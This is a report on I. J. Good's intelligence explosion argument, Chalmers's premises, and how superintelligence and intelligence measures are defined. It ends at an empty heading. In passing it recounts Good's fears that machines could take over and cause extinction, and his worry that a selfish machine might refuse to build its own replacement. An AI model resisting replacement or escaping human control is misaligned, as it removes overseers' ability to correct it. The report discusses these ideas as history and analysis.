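# Intelligence explosion arguments and the definitions of superintelligent systems

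## Good's argument and its background

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of systems designs a more capable one. The name and the standard argument come from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes him only two more sentences, and in numbered steps it runs like this:

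1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity (this is the definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

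Good doesn't write out step 4, but the philosopher David Chalmers does in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the successor, and Chalmers expects a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of".

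### What else Good expected

None of these steps establishes that anyone will build the first machine. Good separately forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this forecast next to the definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

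The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden remarked that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the filmmaker James Barrat, reproduces Good's reply that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

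Good described how this might happen in more detail in a short 1962 piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He took the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a further "small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the baby Newton and better", though he gave no calculation for this percentage. Its builders would educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, with progress far faster than ever before. He guessed that the date would be 1978, "for what it is worth", but no such machine had been built by then or by the end of the century.

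Good was less confident in the 1962 piece than in the famous passage, and several later objections already appear in it. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but if it did, people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for jobs like information retrieval. A brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation. A selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it, so Good suggested letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. An editor's note at the end of the chapter adds that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

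Good had forerunners in John von Neumann and Turing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes lectures from 1949 in which von Neumann, a mathematician, described a critical level of complexity for automata, or self-operating machines. Below that level, automata can build only simpler automata, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Von Neumann's threshold concerns complexity, whereas Good's argument rests on the idea that designers use intelligence to make machines.

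### The proviso that quotations leave out

Good attaches a condition to step 6 that many people leave out when they quote him. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the whole sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, as does Vinge. Chalmers's well-known quotation ends at "need ever make", with a full stop and no ellipsis to mark the omission.

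Omitting the proviso does not affect steps 1 to 5, since it qualifies only the claim about the last invention, but the omission makes Good seem more optimistic than he was. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

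Good still thought the risk worth running. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, writing in the third person, suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

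### Three senses of "singularity"

Barrat points out that Good never used the word "singularity", though many people now use it for what he described. The word has other meanings too, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted its meanings into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The first is about accelerating change. Technology helps produce more technology, so change keeps speeding up, and in the strong version it follows curves smooth enough to forecast from. The usual representative is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) gives his 2005 definition as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Ulam's memorial article *John von Neumann* (1958) describes an older example, a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and the appearance of "some essential singularity"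 beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The wording is Ulam's, though people often credit the phrase to von Neumann. Vinge read the remark as being about ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which we cannot predict the future. In a 1983 column in *Omni*, quoted in the dictionary entry *Singularity*, he wrote that the creation of intelligences greater than our own would take the world "far beyond our understanding". In 1993 he called it a point where "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought machines might bring it about, but so might computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology.

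The third sense is Good's feedback loop, the intelligence explosion itself.

Yudkowsky objected that people mix these views together. He thought their moderate versions support one another but their strong versions contradict one another. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the horizon view, which holds that nobody can make such predictions. It also contradicts the explosion view, which holds that progress should by then have outpaced the old trend.

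Chalmers takes the core sense of "singularity" to be the recursive process that Good described, whether or not anything goes to infinity. This report uses the word in the same sense, and only when describing the work of authors who use it. Otherwise it uses "intelligence explosion".

### Self-improvement, and how people build AI today

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. In its pure form, a machine builds a smarter version of itself, which then builds a still smarter one. Yudkowsky attributes this form to Good in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The term also covers cases in which humans still do much of the work.

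The looser arrangements matter because nobody builds a modern AI system quite as Good's word "design" suggests. His guess about neural circuitry was a good one, since most of today's leading systems are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable numerical settings. Engineers choose the overall structure and a training procedure, and the training determines the settings. A language model, for instance, starts by predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch the procedure adjusts the settings to reduce the errors. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks such as answering questions or writing software, rewarding successful attempts.

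Developers can improve a system by using more computing power, better algorithms, or more or better training data. More computing power means using more chips or faster ones, or running them for longer. Algorithms are the methods by which the system learns and runs, and a better one can reach the same performance with less computation, or higher performance with the same amount. These inputs are hard to separate in practice, because researchers find out whether an algorithm is better largely by running experiments, which require chips. Running a finished system also takes computing power, so the stock of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

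AI can therefore contribute to AI development in several ways. It can write code for experiments, propose new training methods, produce training data or help design chips. Some of these contributions take effect much sooner than others. A laboratory can adopt a new algorithm as soon as it has tested it, but it has to wait for a factory to make a new chip.

### How the argument reached philosophers

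For decades after 1965, academics mostly ignored the argument. Chalmers, who names a few exceptions, writes that Good's article was largely unappreciated in its time and that most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. He suspects that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off.

Chalmers's article grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed the subject would suit a special issue at a party at the end of that year's Tucson consciousness conference. Awret became guest editor, and the 26 commentaries, some invited and some submitted, filled two issues. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a neuroscientist and a physicist.

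In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered the 26 commentaries and grouped them by their view of the claim that a singularity is likely. About four wholeheartedly endorsed it, and about eleven leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholeheartedly so. The count leaves out the commentary by the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote mainly about consciousness.

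Sympathisers outnumbered sceptics by about fifteen to ten, but this is weak evidence about the argument, because more than half of the commentaries were mainly about something else, such as personal identity or how to make a singularity go well. Chalmers lists twelve that focused on whether there will be a singularity, or human-level AI, at all, and by his labels eight of them were sceptical. That majority doesn't settle much either, because by his account only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics (Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky) engaged with his arguments in detail. One of the four firm supporters, the physicist Frank Tipler, argued from the fate of a contracting universe, which has little to do with Good's reasoning.

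What the symposium did leave behind was a standard form of the argument. Chalmers had set it out as a list of premises, the claims from which an argument draws its conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In skeleton it goes:

1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which Chalmers writes as AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
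3. If there is AI+, there will be AI far more intelligent still, which he writes as AI++ or superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers calls the first three lines the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Good's reasoning supports the third.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back. Others are motivational: people might decide that an explosion would be bad and prevent the research, or a machine might decline to build its successor, as Good feared in 1962. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then mean little more than that superintelligence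 will come unless something prevents it. He admits that the distinction is sometimes blurry. A shortage of resources, for example, might stop a system from using a capacity it has, or might mean that it never had the capacity.

Chalmers deliberately kept the time limits loose. By "before long" he meant within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, which he considered conservative compared with the forecasts of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Every line of the argument also relies on comparing systems by their intelligence, and Chalmers assumes at the outset, as a simplification, that a measure for doing so exists.

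## How the levels of intelligence are defined

Chalmers defines the three levels in his premises by comparing machines with humans. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers introduces the mouse with the word "say", so it is an example of a large enough gap, not an exact boundary.

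Anything that counts as AI++ also counts as AI+, and anything that counts as AI+ also counts as human-level AI. The steps between these levels are uneven. A machine that matches an average person still has to pass the upper half of the human range to become AI+, and the extension premise has to cover that gap. A machine only slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human qualifies as AI+. If people differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from mice, most of the increase in intelligence needed to reach superintelligence comes after AI+.

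### Chalmers's stipulations

Chalmers judges intelligence wholly by a system's behaviour, meaning its physical outputs, and its dispositions to behave. He does this to set aside an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argue that a perfect emulation of a brain might still lack a mind or real intelligence. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding could therefore accept the whole argument and still deny that the machines would be intelligent.

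He also stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. This separates Good's explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster computers, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. In principle, either explosion could happen without the other.

The human baseline stays at current standards. Otherwise, drugs or implants that made people more intelligent would also raise the level of "the most intelligent human", and enhanced people could never exceed it. The rule matters in Chalmers's exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, a commentator in the 2012 symposium. Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually bring humanity to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that scores rise by about three points a decade, so 300 years would add 90 points, which would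 reach the level of AI+ at best. If the baseline rose with the population, those 90 points would bring humanity no closer to AI+.

Chalmers counts brains with artificial parts as artificial, at least for people with brain implants and for "extended minds", meaning minds that include technology outside the skull. A person with a good enough implant would therefore be AI+. He leaves open whether a brain enhanced by purely biological means counts too. Oddly, including extended minds means that a mathematician together with the software they rely on might already be an artificial system. If the pair can outperform the most intelligent unaided human, AI+ has already existed for some time. Chalmers can avoid this result by letting the baseline human use tools as well, but his stipulation about artificial parts doesn't settle whether the baseline human has them.

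### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, doesn't match any of Chalmers's levels. It must exceed humans by more than AI+ does, but Good doesn't specify a gap that could be compared with the one between humans and mice, which Chalmers uses to define AI++. Chalmers also measures machines against the single most intelligent human, who won't be the best at everything, while Good's machine has to beat the best person at each activity, including the best chess player at chess and the best physicist at physics.

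This stricter definition guarantees that Good's machine is better at designing machines than any human. An AI+ could have higher overall intelligence than any human and still be worse at designing machines than the best engineers, which Chalmers lists as one way his argument could fail.

No machine could meet Good's definition if "all" is read literally. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has an optimal strategy that many people can learn, so no machine can far surpass them at the game. Good presumably wasn't thinking of cases like this, and later definitions use weaker wording.

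In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields. He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom explicitly ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he didn't consider them intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

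Bostrom relaxed the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An early chapter tentatively requires performance far above the human level in virtually all domains of interest. The next chapter's definition, quoted by the AI researcher Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, is somewhat weaker. It requires a superintelligence to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many broad areas of thought. A chess program meets neither definition, however well it plays. Bostrom admits that the weaker definition is still vague and goes on to distinguish three forms of superintelligence.

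Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. By "much" he means something like multiple orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current cognitive systems include companies and research communities as well as individuals, so no present group qualifies. As an example, Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. A 50% rise in the Earth's population would fall far short. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, but the 2014 definition does not require it, and he allows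 that a collective superintelligence might neglect some catastrophic risk and collapse.

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Its advantage over humans must be at least as large as the human advantage over elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Chalmers's AI++ requires an advantage at least as large as the human advantage over mice. Most people would consider elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees much more intelligent than mice, so a machine could meet Bostrom's definition without meeting Chalmers's.

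Speeding up a mind has different effects from adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the two on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a little sooner than one. A group has to divide the task and spend effort communicating. The notes conclude that a comparable fast mind can generally do anything a group can, at least as well. Groups benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also try different approaches in turn.

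The table compares the definitions. Chalmers defined the three levels in the second to fourth rows, and Bostrom defined every kind of superintelligence below them.

| Term | Human or other yardstick | Tasks | Margin | Do speed or numbers count? | One system or a group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any human, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Unspecified | One machine |
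| Human-level AI | Average human | Overall intelligence, judged by behaviour | None, as a match is enough | Speed alone does not; numbers unspecified | A system; groups unspecified |
| AI+ | Most intelligent human, at current standards | Overall intelligence, judged by behaviour | Any | Speed alone does not; numbers unspecified | A system; groups unspecified |
| AI++ | Most intelligent human, at current standards | Overall intelligence, judged by behaviour | At least the gap between that human and a mouse | Speed alone does not; numbers unspecified | A system; groups unspecified |
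| Superintelligence (1998) | Best human brains | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | "Much smarter" | Speed can give a weak form; numbers alone do not count | One intellect, perhaps on many computers; no companies |
| Superintelligence (2014) | Best current human minds | Many very general domains | "Greatly" | Either can | Either |
| Speed superintelligence | A human intellect | Everything a human intellect can do | Multiple orders of magnitude, in speed | Speed does | One system |
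| Collective superintelligence | Any current cognitive system, groups included | Many very general domains | "Vastly" | Numbers and organisation do | A group, which may merge into one mind |
| Quality superintelligence | Humans | Complex cognitive tasks that matter to humans | At least the gap between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees | Neither is enough | A system |

One of Wilks's two objections to these forms is that speed alone cannot make a superintelligence, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. But a speed superintelligence must also be able to do everything a human intellect can, which no calculator can do.

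Wilks also objects to Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. He finds it odd to expect leaps in quality from speed. Faster processors alone, he says, have not made AI better, and the improvements came from better theories and algorithms and from larger capacity. But Bostrom expects a very fast mind to do the research that leads to a better mind, much as he thinks ordinary humans might eventually do. Wilks's history of processors doesn't count against that, because the processors weren't doing the research.

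### Five years' work in one second

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, achieved in five years with "hundreds of geniuses". That is about 158 million times as fast as the project. If the project had 300 geniuses, the being would do 1,500 person-years of expert work every second.

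One way to build it is to emulate the 300 experts on a computer and run them all 158 million times faster. Another is to write a single program that reaches the same results by a better method. If the being can do this only for bomb physics, rather than for any intellectual work, it fails every definition in the table.

A system that works like 300 experts sped up, and that can do any intellectual work, seems to qualify as Good's ultraintelligent machine, provided that doing the same work far sooner counts as surpassing the people who did it. Good's definition doesn't settle whether it does, but he compared the machine with individuals, and no individual could match the output of 300 experts, even experts working at normal speed.

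Under Chalmers's 2010 stipulations, speed alone doesn't count, so the emulated team is treated as 300 experts working at an ordinary pace. That is human-level AI. It is AI+ only if a team counts as one system that is more intelligent than its best member, which the stipulations don't determine because they cover speed but not team size. The emulated team is not AI++ unless a team of experts at ordinary speed is already as far above the best human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse.

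In 2012 Chalmers replied to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who saw little reason to think AI++ possible. Chalmers argued that even if human brains are close to the best possible algorithms, combining many geniuses and speeding them up might be enough to produce something very close to AI++. He called the resulting being "many levels beyond us", and thought the gap between it and us was at least as large as that between a human and a dog, if not a human and a mouse. The gap would be larger still if hundreds of AI+ systems took the place of the geniuses.

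This is hard to reconcile with the earlier stipulation that speed adds nothing to intelligence, which implies that running the team faster brings it no closer to AI++. The 2012 remark makes more sense as a claim about power, because knowing that such a being was only faster, not more intelligent, would be little help to anyone who had to compete with it.

Under Bostrom's definitions, whether a being is superintelligent depends on how it works. His online *FAQ* (1998) distinguishes weak superintelligence, a human-like brain running at an accelerated speed, from strong superintelligence, which is also better in quality. A sped-up emulation of an expert would be weakly superintelligent. A sped-up emulation of a team is more like the scientific community, which Bostrom excluded partly because nobody can converse with it in real time. That reason doesn't apply to the team, which could hold months'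 worth of meetings before a human listener noticed a pause. His other reason, that a community is not an intellect, may still apply.

By Bostrom's 2014 definitions, each emulated expert is a speed superintelligence and the team as a whole is a collective one. Repeating the Manhattan Project would not show that either is a quality superintelligence, because humans managed that. Nor would it show that the program with the better method is one, since the program would have to solve problems that humans cannot solve in practice, however many work together.

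The example also applies only to the project's thinking. The real project had to separate uranium and build reactors, which could not be done in a second however fast people thought. Wilks makes a similar point about a person with a superfast mind who looks through a telephone directory. The person could compute statistics about the names very quickly but could turn the pages no faster than before.

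### Why speed and intelligence are hard to separate

Hutter wrote his 2012 article partly to work out what an explosion of intelligence, as opposed to speed, would mean. He uses "super-intelligence" for what Chalmers calls AI+ and "hyper-intelligent" for Chalmers's AI++, by which he means incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans.

Hutter considers an agent that acts in an environment. If both speed up by the same factor, the agent's behaviour stays the same, and only someone with an outside clock can tell the difference. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions. But it also learns less about the world per hour of its own thinking, so the benefit of extra thought may be limited. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision and has less time to consider it.

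Extra speed can lead to better decisions. Under a fixed time limit, a chess program that searches through possible moves will look further ahead on a faster computer and usually play better, even though its algorithm hasn't changed. Hutter adds that the benefit depends on the program, since some keep improving with more computation and others level off below the best possible result. He also asks whether the faster of two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs is more intelligent, and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence isn't easy to draw.

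Adding more individuals to a society of machines does not necessarily make any of them more intelligent. The society might invent things faster, and someone who viewed it as a single organism might see an intelligence explosion. Hutter thinks this is possible but not certain. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but he sees no clear sign that decisions improve when more individuals take part.

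A popular counterargument is that speed is plainly different from intelligence. Bostrom's *FAQ* points out that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh also used a dog as his example in 2016 and argued, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), that it will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The example shows that speed can't supply an ability that is missing altogether, but we can infer much less from it about a mind that can already do science. A physicist who thought faster would get to new physics sooner, at least where experiments aren't holding up the work. Bostrom himself doubted that the line between weak and strong superintelligence was clear-cut.

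Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw, and cited the one-second Manhattan Project as an example. He suggested that people can still distinguish faster hardware from better algorithms reasonably well, and can then stipulate which counts as an increase in intelligence.

The rule about speed probably works for engineers who can inspect the system, but it fits poorly with the rule that only outputs matter. The emulated team and the cleverer program might give the same answers at the same moments, and someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which one succeeded because of its speed. Applying the rule about speed therefore means looking inside the system, which the rule about behaviour was supposed to make unnecessary. One repair would be to ask what each system could do with unlimited time. The dog would still lose at chess, and the fast team would be no more intelligent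 than the same team at ordinary speed. But this measure would ignore much of what makes fast machines important.

### What the mouse comparison fixes

The comparison with a mouse sets AI++ far above human intelligence. A machine slightly better than the greatest human scientist is only AI+. The comparison also suggests a difference in kind, since a mouse can't do mathematics at all.

The comparison with a mouse doesn't specify which abilities matter. A mouse is better than a human at following a scent, so "beyond a mouse" must depend on which abilities are selected or how they are weighed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, which would be enough to make the conclusion important.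 This is a fair defence of choosing human abilities, though it doesn't establish how to weigh them against each other.

The comparison also doesn't fix a distance. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a hypothetical scale of intelligence and the most intelligent human scores 100. If "as far beyond" refers to a difference, the human is 90 points above the mouse, and AI++ begins at 190. If it refers to a ratio, the human is ten times as intelligent as the mouse, and AI++ begins at 1,000. In general, if the human scores H and the mouse scores M, the threshold is 2H − M on the first reading and H²/M on the second. As long as no score is below zero, the threshold on the difference reading is at most twice the human score, which is lower than most people would imagine from the comparison with a mouse.

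Chalmers mentions another possible threshold, a fixed multiple of human intelligence such as 100 times, which would be 10,000 on the same made-up scale. He adds that the measure must be one on which such a multiple would reasonably count as superintelligence.

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel use the phrase "orders of magnitude more intelligent", which is closer to this fixed multiple than to the mouse comparison. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, so the phrase makes sense only on a scale where "ten times as intelligent" means something, as "ten times as heavy" does. The mouse comparison requires only a rough judgement that one gap is at least as large as another.

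The two also treat speed differently. Measured by output per hour, the emulated Manhattan Project team is eight orders of magnitude more intelligent than the original, even though its members' ideas are no better. The mouse comparison makes it harder to substitute speed for better thinking, because people are not simply faster than mice.

### Whether the levels are empty

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York and wrote a scathing report for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Pigliucci wrote that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++, and called this a grave sin in a philosophy talk. When audience members pressed Chalmers about intelligence, he said that the argument needed only some quantity G, linked to a set of cognitive capacities. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had not specified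 the quantity, the capacities or the link between them.

The talk probably came before the 2010 article, in which Chalmers thanks a university audience there. Whatever he said in the talk, the article defines all three levels and offers programming ability as a possible G. Pigliucci also objected that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Chalmers agrees in the article, where he does not count speed alone as intelligence and says that hardware trends are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

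Pigliucci also objected that telling AI from AI+ would require a quantitative measure of intelligence, and this objection still holds because the published definitions don't provide one. "More intelligent than the most intelligent human" has the same form as "taller than the tallest human", but everyone knows how to measure height. Chalmers first assumes a measure of intelligence, then argues later in his article that he can do without it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he spends little space defining intelligence. It also says that he uses three quite different conceptions of it. The distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence doesn't answer this criticism, because it classifies ways of being far more intelligent without defining intelligence.

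The levels can still be meaningful without an agreed measure of intelligence. If a machine outperformed the best humans at every intellectual task, it would count as more intelligent than they are on any measure that gives credit for doing those tasks well. Good's definition therefore avoids the need to choose a measure, and Bostrom's 1998 definition nearly does. Machines with uneven abilities are harder to classify. If a system proved theorems better than any mathematician but planned a simple errand worse than a child, whether it was AI+ would depend on how much weight one gave to each task.

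## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale

Chalmers assumes a measure of intelligence that assigns a value to every system, from a mouse to a machine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) separates two problems with this assumption. The first is whether there is any agreed way to rank systems by intelligence. The second is what the numbers mean once there is a ranking, for example whether "twice as intelligent" means anything. Ord thinks people widely recognise the first problem but mostly overlook the second.

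The two problems affect different premises. AI+ requires only that systems can be ranked by intelligence, while AI++ also requires that the sizes of the gaps between them can be compared. Claims that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster require even more than this.

### Ranking people and ranking machines

The main evidence for a single ranking comes from human test scores. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, g, explained this pattern. Later theories put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities in the middle and skills at particular tasks at the bottom. The AI researcher François Chollet reviews this work in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and counts some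 of the field's results among the most reproducible in psychology.

The correlations between test results are solid, but people disagree about what causes them. Chalmers cites an argument by the statistician Cosma Shalizi that g is a statistical artefact. The usual analysis will extract a common factor from any set of tests whose results all correlate, whether one ability produces the results or hundreds do. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. People who are good at running marathons tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, so a statistician could extract a physical g factor from their results. That factor wouldn't show that a very fit person can handle every physical task, including surviving on the surface of Venus.

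Even if g is a real property of human minds, it might not extend to machines. g describes how people differ on tasks that people can do, since test designers have no reason to include tasks that nobody can do. In the 1970s many researchers thought that championship chess would require planning, learning and most of the other faculties human players use. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it could do nothing but play chess. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after training on 45,000 years' worth of play, yet weaker players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

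Those were narrow programs. Systems that do many kinds of work might show correlations of their own, and tests of a large number of them could reveal a common factor. But that factor would describe how the machines differ from one another and wouldn't put a machine and a human on the same scale.

Humans are specialised too. People shown a small number of points on a map can find a nearly optimal short route through all of them, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. Humans would rank lower on a test with many problems like the second. More generally, the No Free Lunch theorem shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. A useful measure therefore has to give some problems more weight than others.

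### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and another AI researcher, Shane Legg, proposed a way of weighting the problems. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one head works well if the coins are fair, but a more intelligent player keeps track of the results and changes the guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

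An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
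- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A program needs a computer to run on, so Legg and Hutter choose an idealised one, a universal Turing machine, and call it the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
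- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns, as these people do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

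Deep Blue scores very low on the formula, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have brought reward would score higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so universal intelligence is a definition and not a practical test. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. They suggest that human brains may be so specialised for processing sensory input that people score not much higher than some learning algorithms. If so, a system might not need a high score to count as AI+.

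The choice of reference machine causes a more serious problem. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. Because the weights are powers of two, a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can change the scores drastically. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives the highest reward forever or no reward forever. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Using similar constructions, they show that AIXI can score close to zero while other agents score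 close to one, and that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

One defence of the formula is that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, and the formula might well rank a mathematician above a mouse with either of two sensible machines. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter report that a 2010 attempt failed. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. The formula therefore can't settle a ranking that people seriously dispute, because each side could choose a reference machine that favours its answer.

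*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different problem. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, but almost all environments are more complex than that. Two agents could therefore perform very differently in most environments and have nearly the same score. The problem is less serious than it sounds, because a short program can define a very hard task, such as factoring large numbers.

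### Chollet's efficiency and Dennett's objection

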